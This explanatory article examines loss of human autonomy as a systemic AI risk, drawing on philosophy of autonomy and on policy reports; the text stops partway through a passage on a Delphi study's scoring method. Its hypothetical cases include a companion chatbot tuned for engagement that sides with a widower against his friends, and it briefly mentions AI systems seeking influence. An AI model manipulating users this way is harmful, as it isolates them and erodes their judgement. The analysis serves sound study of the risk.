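# Loss of human autonomy as a risk from AI in governance debates

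## The claim and the debates in which it is made

Loss of human autonomy, as a risk from artificial intelligence (AI), is the possibility that people, institutions or whole societies hand so many decisions to AI systems that they stop governing themselves. This could happen through a long series of choices that each look reasonable to whoever makes them, because the choice saves a person an hour, clears an office's backlog, or helps a firm keep up with a rival that has already automated. At some point the people who used to make the decisions no longer do, and they may have lost the means to start again. The risk does not depend on an AI system rebelling or a criminal taking one over.

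Someone might start by asking an AI assistant for three restaurants and picking one. After a few months of good dinners, she tells it to book without asking her. Later it chooses her holidays and her electricity contract, drafts her replies to friends, and selects the news she reads. She can still overrule it, but she has stopped looking at the alternatives, and her sense of what she enjoys now comes partly from what it has shown her. Whether she has lost anything is debatable, since many people would gladly never think about an electricity contract again. The worry is about a later stage, when she could not say why she lives as she does, or could not run these parts of her life herself if she wanted to.

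Suppose a ministry that pays disability benefits buys a system that reads applications and recommends approval or refusal, and an official has to sign every decision. In the first year, the officials read the files and sometimes disagree with the system. But they have to justify each disagreement in writing, while agreeing takes one click, and the ministry soon sets staffing levels that assume the faster pace. Experienced officials retire, and their successors have never judged a file without first seeing a recommendation. The law still names the official as the one who decides, but in practice the system's output determines who gets the money, and the staff could not work without it for a month if the minister asked them to.

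Both stories begin with delegation, which here means letting an AI system make or carry out a decision that a person or institution would otherwise make. Delegation is ordinary and often harmless, as when people rely on doctors, accountants, spouses or thermostats. It becomes a surrender of autonomy when it goes so far, or becomes so hard to reverse, that those who delegated no longer control the matter. The diner drifts towards this through convenience, and she can turn back fairly easily. Competition is a stronger pressure than convenience. A shop whose rivals let software reset their prices every minute may lose customers if it puts a person back in charge of its own prices, even if every shopkeeper in town would prefer the old way.

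### General-purpose AI and AI agents

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes AI systems broadly, as machines that work out from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, texts, recommendations or decisions. This description includes narrow systems, which are built for one task or a few similar ones, such as spam filters and programs that look for tumours in X-rays.

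The debate about autonomy is mostly about general-purpose AI, which can perform a wide variety of tasks. ChatGPT, for example, can draft a letter, explain a blood test and write computer code. This breadth matters to the claim because a general-purpose system can take over decisions about meals, holidays and friendships, whereas a narrow system can take over only one kind of decision.

Developers train such a system rather than writing out its behaviour as rules. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes the stages of this process. In pre-training, developers expose a model (a large network of adjustable numbers, or "weights") to vast amounts of text, images or other data, and the weights shift until the model has picked up the patterns in the data. In post-training, they refine the model, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. They then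 build the model into a system by adding features such as a chat window, content filters and web access. The ministry's official therefore cannot look up the rule that produced a refusal, as she could with an ordinary program. Many newer systems write out intermediate steps before they answer, but she would still need some reason to trust that those steps reflect what produced the recommendation.

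Several parties shape the recommendation before the official sees it. One company may have trained the model, another may have built the benefits software around it, and the ministry may have chosen the settings.

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts towards a goal using tools, with little step-by-step instruction. Developers make one by surrounding a model with software, called scaffolding, that gives it features such as a memory, a web browser and control of a computer. For example, an agent can buy a train ticket to Lyon, whereas a chatbot can only list the trains. The United Nations panel describes agents that execute code, manage other agents and operate entire computers, and cites a study in which the length of the software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months.

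The step from chatbot to agent makes a large difference to who decides. Someone has to act on a chatbot's answer, which gives them a moment to reconsider. An agent removes that moment unless someone deliberately restores it through human oversight, the general term for arrangements that let people understand, review, correct or stop what an AI system does. One strict form is the "human in the loop", where a person reviews and approves each action before the system carries it out. The benefits ministry is an awkward case because it has a human in the loop for every file, but the officials no longer use their chance to review.

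### How the debate sorts the risks

Policy documents often divide the risks of general-purpose AI by cause, and Bengio and colleagues use the common version, which has three categories. Malicious use is the deliberate use of AI to do harm, through fraud, cyberattacks, manipulation or weapons. Malfunctions occur when a system fails to work as its developer or user intended. They range from invented facts and faulty code to loss of control, in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Systemic risks arise from the way widespread use of AI changes how people behave and how organisations and societies work, and they can arise even when every system works as intended and every user means well.

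Loss of human autonomy falls in the systemic category, alongside effects on the labour market. The category suits this unusual risk because, if the loss happened in a ministry, an investigator who went through its records would find no attacker or bug.

The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, to mean large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models, so a passage on systemic risk in EU law is usually about a different risk. The categories also overlap. Bengio and colleagues define a "passive loss of control", in which broad adoption of AI undermines human control because people rely on it too much for decisions or other important functions of society. This is very close to the ministry's situation, although the term "loss of control" suggests runaway machines. Other bodies use different categories. The United Nations panel, for example, arranges its findings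 by domain and puts autonomy in a chapter with cultural and individual flourishing and the safety of children.

Two neighbouring risks come up so often in the same discussions that they need defining at the start.

Abuse of AI, also called misuse, is the deliberate use of AI by people to harm, deceive or oppress others. A scammer who clones a daughter's voice to get money from her parents abuses AI, and so does a government that uses AI to hunt down dissidents.

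Concentration of control means that a few companies, states or people gain power over AI systems, and with it the power those systems confer. This can happen by force, by stealth, or through ordinary commerce if only a handful of firms can afford to build the most capable systems.

The benefits ministry shows how abuse and concentration of control differ, at first sight, from surrender of autonomy. It is abuse if the minister secretly has the system adjusted to turn down applicants from districts that voted for the opposition. He intends harm and makes the decision himself, using the officials' signatures as cover. Control is concentrated if one company supplies the benefits systems of forty countries and can change the criteria in all of them with a software update. The company may intend nothing worse than profit, but its managers now decide who counts as disabled, or could do so whenever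 they wanted.

In a pure case of surrender, neither of these things happens. The ministry might even have built the system itself. The officials and the managers who set their workload intend to get money to applicants sooner, and there may be no identifiable person who ends up deciding. Real cases will often mix the three. For example, a company can grow powerful because millions of customers delegate to it for convenience, and officials who sign whatever appears on the screen will also sign what a dishonest minister has put there.

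### Where the debate takes place

The claim appears in academic philosophy and research institute publications, but much of the international discussion takes place in a few forums.

- The AI summits gather governments, companies, researchers and civil-society groups. The United Kingdom hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and meetings in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed; the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives 21 and 22 June 2027 as the dates of the fifth.
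- The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who assess the evidence on non-military AI each year. The UN General Assembly created it in August 2025, and the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel is explicit that it sets no rules and prescribes no policy.
- The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the United Nations platform on which all governments, together with companies, academics and civil society, discuss the subject. It first met in Geneva in July 2026 and meets next in New York in May 2027.
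- The Council of Europe (2026), a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, is the home of the first legally binding international treaty on AI, which had 21 signatories by June 2026.
- The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, maintains a database of AI incidents and drew up scenarios of AI progress to 2030 for the *International AI Safety Report*.
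- The European Union makes binding law for its member states, above all the AI Act.

The groups in these debates overlap. Governments at Bletchley Park asked for a shared account of the science, which became the *International AI Safety Report*, and experts nominated by the EU, the OECD and the UN advised on it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the UN panel, so agreement between the two carries less weight than agreement between independent bodies would.

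Politicians tend to describe the risk more broadly than researchers do. The United Nations introduces its Dialogue with a remark by Secretary-General António Guterres that the question is whether "we will govern this transformation together – or let it govern us". This is a good slogan but a vague one, because a transformation cannot literally govern and "us" could mean each person, each country or the human species. Someone might agree with Guterres because they fear runaway machines, foreign monopolies, or people gradually getting used to clicking "approve".

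### Autonomy of persons, states and machines

The word "autonomy" itself causes a similar difficulty, since writers on AI use it of three quite different things, often within one document.

Human autonomy is a person's effective ability to set goals that reflect their own values and to act on them. The diner may be losing this ability. Philosophers disagree about what exactly it consists of, but this rough definition is enough to begin with.

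The autonomy of states largely means independence from other states and from foreign suppliers. The United Nations panel uses the word this way when it writes that countries increasingly need computing power within their own borders for their autonomy and national security. This is easy to confuse with collective autonomy, the ability of a group, such as a people, to decide its own course. A country that owns its chips, data centres and models depends on no foreign supplier, but it would lack collective autonomy if its citizens and officials left every decision to those models.

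AI autonomy is the degree to which an AI system acts without human direction. When the United Nations panel writes of agents with "increasing autonomy", it means that people supervise them less. Engineers commonly consider this an advantage. Greater AI autonomy can also increase the user's autonomy. For example, a blind person whose agent can fill in forms on inaccessible websites may run more of her own affairs than before. But it can also reduce the user's autonomy, as it did for the diner.

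A promise to "strengthen autonomy" means little unless it is clear whose autonomy is meant. If the benefits ministry replaced its foreign AI supplier with a domestic one and then stopped requiring officials to sign off on the system's decisions, the state and the machine would both gain autonomy, while the officials would lose what little role they still had.

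## What human autonomy is and what it would mean to surrender it

A document can refer explicitly to human autonomy without defining it. Bengio and colleagues describe it as self-rule, which covers both choosing one's goals and acting on them. They divide it into authenticity and agency. Authenticity means having values and motives that are one's own and not the result of manipulation or deception. Agency is the opportunity, ability and freedom to carry out one's choices. Both depend on competence, meaning understanding, planning and self-regulation.

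A woman who lets an AI assistant choose her restaurants could lose authenticity, agency and competence separately. If the assistant quietly favours places that pay its maker, and she comes to love them as a result, her tastes are less authentic, though she can still eat wherever she likes. If restaurants start taking bookings only from AI agents, she has less agency, though her tastes may be entirely her own. And if she has forgotten how to compare two electricity contracts, she has lost some competence.

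The distinction between authenticity and agency predates the *International AI Safety Report*. Carina Prunkl, who later became one of the report's two lead writers, drew it in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence* (2023) to clear up confusion in AI guidelines. Many guidelines promise to protect autonomy, but some, such as the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics, never define it, and others explain it in different ways. An expert group of the European Commission wrote of freedom from unjustified coercion, deception and manipulation, the OECD of a "capacity for human determination", and Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls of human decision-making power.

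A regulator who wanted to protect all these kinds of autonomy would need quite unrelated rules. Stopping a firm like Cambridge Analytica, which tried to manipulate voters, might require limits on personal data and political advertising. Letting a passenger overrule a driverless car requires a manual control, such as a brake pedal. Prunkl calls the result a "patchwork" of seemingly disjoint recommendations.

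According to Prunkl, people who worry about manipulation are worried about authenticity, while people who want humans to keep control of decisions are worried about agency. The threats to authenticity include manipulation, false beliefs, and people's tendency to adapt their preferences to the options a system shows them. The threats to agency include lost opportunities, as when a biased algorithm keeps a patient from treatment, as well as lost liberties, paternalism, and the loss of competence that might follow when people routinely outsource decisions.

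Prunkl therefore treats competence as part of agency, whereas Bengio and colleagues treat it as a basis for both parts of autonomy. The later arrangement seems better, because someone who cannot follow an explanation of her pension will have trouble both working out what she wants from it and getting it.

Some philosophers would object to including agency in autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) separates autonomy, which concerns whether the desires that move a person are her own, from freedom, which concerns whether she can act on them. A prisoner with firm convictions lacks freedom but may be autonomous in this narrower sense. The AI debate needs the wider sense, because the benefits officials who sign whatever the system recommends still have their own values but no longer make the decisions.

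### What makes a desire one's own

The most influential account of authenticity comes from a 1971 paper by Harry Frankfurt. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke. A second-order desire is a desire to have a first-order desire. Frankfurt cared most about a narrower kind, the second-order volition, which is wanting a particular desire to move one to act. Course notes from Pomona College illustrate the difference with Frankfurt's example of a doctor who would like to feel a craving for drugs, to understand his patients, but does not want the craving to make him take any.

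Frankfurt then compares an unwilling addict with a willing one. The unwilling addict wants the drug but wishes that this want did not move him, so when he takes it he can truthfully say that "a force other than his own" made him do it. The willing addict is delighted with his habit. He could not stop if he tried, but Frankfurt holds that he takes the drug freely, because he wants his desire for it to move him.

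Frankfurt's account was about free will, but later writers used it as a model of autonomy. Gerald Dworkin's version at first required people to identify with their desires. However, people's actions can clearly be their own even when they disapprove of them, as when a man dislikes his own temper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, this is partly why Dworkin later required only the capacity to ask whether one identifies with a desire. He also cared about whether other people had manipulated the person's deliberation.

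A deeper problem with endorsement is that someone who has manipulated a person's desires may well have manipulated her opinion of those desires too. Checking that opinion against a third-order desire doesn't help, since that desire could also have been manipulated, and so could a fourth-order one.

John Christman argues that a person's autonomy depends partly on how she came to hold her values. Two women might both prize obedience and approve of prizing it, one after years of doubt and the other after attending a school that punished every question. Their desires now have the same structure, so Frankfurt's account gives no basis for distinguishing them. Christman asks how each woman came to value obedience and whether she would feel alienated from that value if she reflected on it critically. She need not have chosen everything about herself to be autonomous. Nobody picks a native language,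 for example, and a woman who feels at home in hers is no less autonomous for being unable to change it.

Prunkl concludes from Christman that observing people's behavior is not enough to determine whether an AI system manipulates them. Someone also has to give them a chance to reflect and then ask whether they stand by their decisions.

### Options and other people

A person could pass all of these tests and still have very little to decide. Joseph Raz imagined a man who has fallen into a pit and cannot climb out. He has enough food, and he is free to decide when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his left ear. He may endorse all these choices, but none of them matters much. Raz also imagined a woman on an island where a fierce animal hunts her day and night. Her choices matter enormously, but they all serve survival, leaving no room for any other purpose.

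Davradou and Wood (2000), in *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics*, list Raz's three conditions for autonomy: appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence. Philosophers disagree about what makes a range adequate. Raz thinks that autonomy is valuable only in pursuit of the good, so people lose nothing of value when bad options disappear. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* rejects this as too strong. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, adds that an environment that supports autonomy has a conservative side, which is in tension with an eager embrace of new technology. New technology adds options but can also remove old ones, such as a customer's option to speak to a person by telephone.

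Relational accounts start from a different objection, that older theories seem to leave out the self-ruling individual's family, employer and country. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, quoted in Baumann (2008), describe these accounts as sharing the conviction that "persons are socially embedded" and form their identities within relationships. Some relational accounts claim only that people need others in order to become autonomous, as a child needs someone to teach her to argue. Others claim that autonomy partly consists in standing in the right relations, so that a person under someone else's control lacks it however she feels about her situation.

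One relational idea especially relevant to AI is Paul Benson's argument that a person must trust her own judgement, and feel entitled to answer for it, before she can govern herself. Someone might reason well and hold values that are her own, but if a person she trusts has convinced her that her judgement is worthless, she will not act on it. A person can also be wrong to trust her own judgement.

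Several of these disputes stem from a disagreement about whether autonomy limits what a person may value. Reath (1998), in *Autonomy, ethical*, describes two approaches. On the first, any values are compatible with autonomy, provided the person accepts them on her own. On the second, she must be able to correct her values in the light of objectively reasonable ones. Monks, soldiers and obedient wives can count as autonomous under the first approach. The second provides grounds for criticising oppression that the victims have learned to like, but it requires somebody to decide which lives are acceptable.

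### Four tests for surrender

None of these accounts says how much delegation is too much. Four tests help to place a case.

- **Was the handover informed?** The person should know roughly what she is handing over, to what sort of system, and in whose interest it works.
- **Was it voluntary?** Threats and manipulation rule this out. So, in part, does a lack of alternatives, as when every rival shop has already automated.
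- **Can it be reversed?** A legal right to take the decision back is not enough. She also needs the skill, the information and somewhere else to go.
- **How much of life does it cover?** Philosophers distinguish local autonomy, over one trait or activity, from the general condition of being an autonomous person. A smoker who cannot quit is helpless about cigarettes and may otherwise run her life very well.

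Whether the handover was informed and voluntary determines whether it was the person's own act. How much autonomy she has left afterwards depends on whether she can reverse it and how much it covers, so someone can consent fully and still be left with little.

The first two of the four cases below are everyday ones. A driver follows satellite navigation, and a patient accepts a diagnosis from an AI system with a very good record. In the third, a widower talks every evening to a companion chatbot (one designed for emotional relationships) whose maker has tuned it to keep people talking. For two years it has sided with him whenever he complained about his old friends, and he now rarely sees them. He says, sincerely, that he has never been happier. In the fourth, a country has voted to let benevolent AI planners run it. They set taxes, assign housing and draft laws, and they do it well. Thirty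 years later the country has no poverty, and nobody can remember a serious argument about policy.

| Case | Informed? | Voluntary? | Reversible? | How much of life? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation | Yes, more or less | Yes | Yes, while there are maps and road signs | Finding the way |
| Reliable diagnosis | Yes, if the patient knows how often it errs | Yes, unless no doctor is available | Usually, through a second opinion before treatment | One decision, possibly a grave one |
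| Companion chatbot | No, since he does not know it is steering him | Nobody forces him | In principle, but less so as friendships lapse | Evenings, moods, friendships |
| Benevolent planners | For the founding voters, perhaps | For the majority who voted for it | Only if somebody still knows how to govern | Nearly everything that people decide together |

The driver keeps her autonomy on every account. She chose the destination, and the device probably adds to her agency by getting her to places she would not have found. She may lose some sense of direction, but someone who never valued it has little reason to regret that.

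A patient who accepts an AI system's diagnosis may understand nothing of how the system reached it, but she need not be surrendering her autonomy, even though the stakes are high. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes a reasons-responsive account, on which people govern themselves when they can recognise and act on the reasons that apply to them. On this account, a patient who ignored the system's good track record in order to think for herself would be governing herself worse, because that record is an excellent reason to believe the diagnosis.

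But a diagnosis is a statement of fact, whereas a treatment plan depends on her values. Whether to accept six months of nausea for a one-in-five chance of another three years depends on what she wants from the time. If she accepts the system's recommendation as she accepted the diagnosis, she has let it decide a question about her values, and its record with tumours is no evidence that it can do that well. The diagnosis and the recommendation are easy to confuse, particularly if they appear on the same page.

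### Where the accounts part company

The accounts disagree about the widower. On Frankfurt's, he looks like the willing addict, because he wants the chatbot's company and is glad that he wants it. He is therefore acting freely, regardless of how he came to want it. But if tuning a product to hold his attention counts as manipulation, he seems to fail both Dworkin's requirement that deliberation be free of manipulation and Raz's condition of independence. He would have as many options as ever, but the tuning would interfere with how he chooses among them.

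Christman's verdict would depend on how the man reacted to two years of transcripts, with the places marked where the chatbot had egged him on against his friends. He might be horrified, or he might shrug and say that his friends were never much good. Christman's account treats these as different cases, although the chatbot did the same thing in both. This test is also hard to apply in practice, because the man would naturally talk the transcripts over with the chatbot.

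A relational theorist would look at the man's friends, who used to contradict him. Hearing disagreement from people who liked him probably helped him keep his judgement in order. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Situating Vulnerability* that the harm of such products arises over the whole course of a relationship, as decisions "migrate to the system" or the system shapes them without the user noticing. Each reply may be kind and sensible when read alone. They also point to evidence that companion chatbots have helped isolated people, including suicidal students with nobody else to talk to, so they do not think making chatbots colder would make them safe. The same chatbot might increase the autonomy of a man who had no friends to lose.

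The planned society is a harder case still. Its citizens endorse their lives wholeheartedly, so on Frankfurt's account they have lost no autonomy. On a historical account, the founders may be autonomous while their grandchildren are not, because the planners designed the schools that formed the grandchildren's values. But every child gets values from an upbringing she didn't choose, so that alone can't show that the grandchildren lack autonomy. Their autonomy would depend on whether the schools left them able to question what they were taught. If the schools did not, then on accounts that stress reasoning, the planners govern them.

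Another worry is that if the planners settle everything on which other people's lives depend, the citizens' choices could start to resemble those of the man in Raz's pit, who decides little more than when to eat. This could happen even if the citizens had a thousand hobbies, careers and cuisines to choose from, which is a far richer life than most people have had. Someone who cares mainly about private life will not find this very troubling, and she may be right.

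People in John Stuart Mill's day often said that a good despot would be the best government, if one could be sure of getting one. In *Considerations on Representative Government*, Mill first points out that such a despot would have to be all-seeing and correctly informed about every branch of administration in every district, with only the same twenty-four hours in a day as a labourer. No human king could do this, but a sufficiently capable AI system might.

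Mill then grants the assumption but argues that the result would still be bad, because one superhuman mind would be managing "a mentally passive people". People with no part in public affairs stop thinking about them, and then stop caring. Mill concedes that a despot could undo a considerable part of this harm by allowing a free press and local councils, because people could again develop a capacity for public affairs. But the despot could take these liberties back at any moment. Mill even considers a good despotism worse than a bad one in a civilised country, because it leaves people without the spirit to resist whoever comes next.

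Much of this is a prediction about psychology, and Mill gives little evidence for it. He offers some remarks on Rome and some on "Oriental" peoples, and the latter are better evidence of Victorian prejudice than of the effects of despotism. Citizens with no part in politics might put their energy into science or football. But the point about sufferance does not depend on psychology, and would hold even if everyone in the planned society were lively and curious.

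### The freedom to delegate

An obvious objection is that choosing to delegate is itself an exercise of autonomy. The driver, the patient and the founding voters chose to let something else handle their own affairs. Calling this a loss seems to treat autonomy as a chore that people must keep doing themselves, whether or not they want to.

This objection is strong. The Stanford entry on personal autonomy notes that an agent has to treat her own judgement as authoritative "even if it is only the judgment" that she should follow someone else. The alternative also looks unattractive, because if a free, rational and unmanipulated choice to live under another's direction is not autonomous, then the word covers only lives that the theorist approves of. That view could easily lead to stopping people, for their own good, from delegating, which is the kind of paternalism that respect for autonomy is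 supposed to prevent.

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill defends individual choice but makes an exception for a person who sells himself into slavery. He argues that society should leave a man's voluntary choices alone out of regard for his liberty, and because choosing something is evidence that he finds it desirable, or at least bearable. A man who sells himself gives up all future use of his liberty, which defeats the purpose of letting him choose. His staying is no longer evidence that he finds his condition desirable or bearable, because he cannot leave. Mill concludes that the principle of freedom cannot require that he be "free not to be free".

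Very little delegation to AI resembles slavery. The driver can switch the device off, and no one will force her to keep using it. Mill also concedes that ordinary life constantly requires people to accept limits on their freedom. As a reason to reject delegation, then, the slavery argument applies only where the handover is both permanent and nearly total. Of the four cases, only the planned society meets both conditions.

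Companies and ministries can cite continued use of a system as proof that its users are happy with it. This is good evidence as long as people could stop using the system, but it gets weaker as they lose the skills, rival services or friends they would need to stop. The benefits officials use the system every morning, but they could not run the office without it, so their use of it is almost no evidence of whether they want it.

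Self-binding agreements show that irreversibility alone does not make a decision a surrender of autonomy. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and he told them to ignore him if he begged to be released. A gambler might ask a casino to turn him away for five years. Both make a decision hard to reverse, and most people would say they govern themselves better for it. Reath (1998), in *Normative dimensions of autonomy*, likewise finds nothing in the main conceptions of autonomy that rules out reflectively taking on binding obligations.

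The difference seems to be who decided what the commitment would involve. Ulysses decided exactly what would happen, for how long and why, and the rope held him to it. A woman who tells her agent to lock her savings away for five years does the same. But if she tells it to manage her money permanently at its discretion, she binds herself to decisions she knows nothing about. Mill cites Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that agreements about personal relations or services should never bind anyone beyond a limited time, and he doubts that any contracts, except perhaps those about money, should leave no liberty to withdraw. But Mill adds that withdrawing can wrong people who have built their plans on the arrangement. A hospital that has reorganised itself around a diagnostic system cannot drop it suddenly without hurting patients.

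Even real consent may not settle the matter, because there is often no single act of consent to examine. The slave signs a contract, but the diner agrees to a booking, then to a holiday, then to a draft reply, and no one ever asks whether she wants to give up running her life. Agreeing to each step does not mean she agreed to the overall result. If the assistant has meanwhile shaped her tastes, her approval of that result is partly its product, which raises the problem with endorsement again.

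People also delegate things that are not theirs. *On Liberty* argues that a person should be free to do as he likes in his own concerns, but not in acting for another on the pretext that the other's affairs are his own. The freedom to delegate is therefore a good defence for someone who lets a system choose her restaurants, but a poor one for a ministry. When the benefits officials let the system decide, they give away the applicants' claim to have an accountable person judge their case, and the applicants never agreed to that. The same goes for parents who leave a child's upbringing to a chatbot.

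Mill also thought people should do things themselves, even where officials would do them better, because it exercises their judgement. He gave juries as an example. He acknowledged that this was an argument about development, not liberty. So it may give a government reason to leave some decisions to citizens, but it gives nobody the right to make adults practise a skill such as map reading.

### Peoples and states

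The Greeks used the word "autonomy" for a city that lived under its own laws, and the word was later applied to persons. The analogy still works in part, since a people and a person who claim autonomy both deny outsiders the authority to run their affairs.

The Stanford entry on personal autonomy also explains where the analogy fails. Only the agent herself can initiate her actions, so she cannot help having a kind of authority over them. No government has this kind of authority, since anyone can coherently deny that the people in office have a right to be there. But it is easier to see when a government has lost control. If an army dictates which laws the president will approve, an observer can identify two separate parties and tell which one is giving the orders. A single mind has no such parties, which is why philosophers have so much trouble saying when a desire is "external" to the person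 who has it. A state's loss of autonomy should therefore be easier to detect than the widower's. An auditor could, for example, count how often ministers overrule the planners.

For a people rather than an individual, agency is the power to change course and have the change carried out. Mill's example of its absence is tsarist Russia. The tsar could send any official to Siberia, but he could not govern without the officials or against their will, because they could veto a decree by not acting on it. Mill thought this danger grew as the bureaucracy became more capable. A people could lose this power to an AI system that never withheld its cooperation, if nobody else knew how to do administrative work such as paying pensions.

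A people's competence is spread across many individuals. Mill admired the Americans because any group of them, left without a government, could improvise one. A country could keep this kind of competence even if most of its citizens delegated heavily, as long as enough of them did not.

Authenticity is the hardest part of autonomy to apply to a people, because a people has no single set of desires to endorse. Jürgen Habermas offers a substitute. He argues that laws are legitimate when the citizens they affect actually support them through public discussion, and that individual rights are needed to protect that discussion. If citizens took their political opinions ready-made from the AI system that also drafted the laws, they could still vote, but their votes would reflect very little of their own judgment.

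The tests for surrender are also stricter for a country, because a majority that hands over control binds the minority and people not yet born, while a person who hands over her finances binds herself. Constitutions also bind minorities and later generations, but they usually include an amendment procedure. Mill accepted that a free nation in an extreme emergency might confer absolute power for a strictly limited time, if the holder used all of it to remove obstacles to the nation's freedom. By that standard, a country might reasonably let an AI system allocate its hospital beds for six months of an epidemic, as long as somebody kept the old procedures and the staff to run them.

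Personal autonomy can also conflict with collective autonomy. If millions of people each make a sensible decision to delegate, their society might lose abilities that none of them meant to give up. Bengio and colleagues describe a possibility of this kind, which they call highly speculative, in which individual losses accumulate until they affect society more broadly. Conversely, a society that governs itself effectively might vote to ban companion chatbots, which would leave the widower with one fewer choice about how to spend his evenings.

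## Which policy analyses name the risk and how serious they judge it

Policy writers worried about handing decisions to AI before they had a settled name for the risk. *Capabilities and Risks from Frontier AI*, a discussion paper the British government published in October 2023 for the Bletchley Park summit, said that people were already ceding control of some decisions to AI systems and that commercial and geopolitical competition could push them to cede more. In *The Age of AI* (2021), Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher had raised a more philosophical worry, that people would come to accept the conclusions of machines whose reasoning they could not follow, much as people before the Enlightenment accepted authority without explanation. Kissinger returned to this worry in *Genesis* (2024),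 written with Schmidt and the former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie and published a year after Kissinger's death.

The British paper is mainly about agency, since it concerns who makes the decisions. Kissinger's books are more about competence, because someone who cannot follow an argument cannot judge whether to accept it. The books are essays and include little measurement.

The British paper's discussion of loss of control covered both people handing decisions to AI and the possibility that AI systems might seek influence for themselves. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) also discusses the two together. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd wrote it for RAND, an American research institute that does much of its work for the US military. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. One of the five problems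 is that AI systems might become actors in their own right. Under this problem, Mitre and Predd warn that growing reliance on AGI could erode human agency until people have little choice but to defer to systems they do not fully understand. They consider AGI plausible enough to plan for, but they don't estimate how likely this loss of agency is. Their readers are security officials, who would have reason to worry about an AI system that ran the power grid in ways no engineer could follow, even if it supplied power reliably.

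### The scientific assessments

By 2026 the main international assessments treated autonomy as a separate topic. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the second *International AI Safety Report* to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition had covered. The section on autonomy, one of only two on systemic risks, runs to about seven pages, nearly as many as the one on loss of control.

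The space the report gives to loss of autonomy is a poor guide to how likely it considers the risk. The report selects risks for being new and uncertain as well as serious, and says that some are already causing documented harm while others could be severe if they happened. Loss of autonomy has elements of both. The report can draw on early studies of individual users, but it calls the spread of these losses to society as a whole highly speculative. It gives no probability for either and makes no policy recommendations.

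According to a disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it, so its concern about autonomy cannot be attributed to them. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to its advisory panel, but these experts gave only technical feedback. The printed list of nominating countries includes China and India but not the United States. India's minister for information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, does name human autonomy in a foreword as one of the wider impacts of AI, alongside labour markets and the concentration of power.

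The report's more than 20 writers included Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who helped develop the thesis of gradual disempowerment, the idea that humans could lose influence over society step by step. So people who take the society-wide version of the risk very seriously helped write a report that calls it highly speculative. This might be because the report had to reflect what a large and varied group could support. They may also think the risk is speculative but still worth years of work.

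Bengio and colleagues intended their narrower report to complement the broader work of the United Nations' scientific panel. The panel's *Preliminary Report*, published in July 2026, names autonomy in the heading of one of its domains and describes the evidence as still emerging. This mild judgement could mean either that the effects are small or that researchers have only begun to look for them. Autonomy also shares its heading with other matters, such as the safety of children, and a country could do well on one and badly on another. The society run by benevolent AI planners, for example, might protect children well while leaving people little autonomy.

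### A definition that experts could score

The AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) defines the risk more exactly. In this database, Peter Slattery and colleagues sorted 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks into seven domains and 24 categories. Category 5.2, "loss of human agency and autonomy", covers people delegating key decisions to AI systems and AI systems making decisions in ways that diminish human control and autonomy. According to the repository, people might then feel disempowered, lose the ability to shape a fulfilling life, or become "cognitively enfeebled".

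All three results happen to individuals. The definition does not mention an office that can no longer do its own work or a people that can no longer change its government's course, although both could fit under "key decisions".

The word "feel" in the full definition also matters, because neither the citizens of the planned society nor the widower who talks to his chatbot every evening feels disempowered. MIT's summary for the public, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, shortens the definition to say that people might be left disempowered. This version describes people's situation rather than their feelings, so it better fits a contented person who has lost control of her affairs.

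The repository also spreads what philosophers call autonomy over several categories. Category 5.1, "overreliance and unsafe use", covers people who trust AI systems too much or grow emotionally dependent on them, and its definition includes compromised autonomy as a possible result. Category 3.1, on false or misleading information, includes the harm that inaccurate beliefs do to users' autonomy. The widower would probably belong in 5.1 and the benefits ministry in 5.2, while a voter misinformed by a chatbot would belong in 3.1. Any score for category 5.2 therefore leaves out part of the risk, including much of what threatens authenticity.

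### What 272 experts thought

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used these 24 categories to ask AI experts which risks matter most. They ran a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which participants answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own answers. This is meant to let participants learn from each other without deferring to the most senior. The study ran from September to November 2025 and recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds.

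The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. They considered the five years to 2030 under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue what they already do and add no measures aimed specifically at AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, prints the question, which asked how likely each level of harm was to occur from the risk over the period. The levels run from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), and a risk's severity score is the average level, weighted by the points. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives an example. Suppose the points are 20 for negligible, 30 for minor, 30 for substantial, 15 for severe and 5 for catastrophic. The score is then

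(0.20 × 1) + (0.30 × 2) + (0.30 × 3) + (0.15 × 4) + (0.05 × 5) = 2.55.

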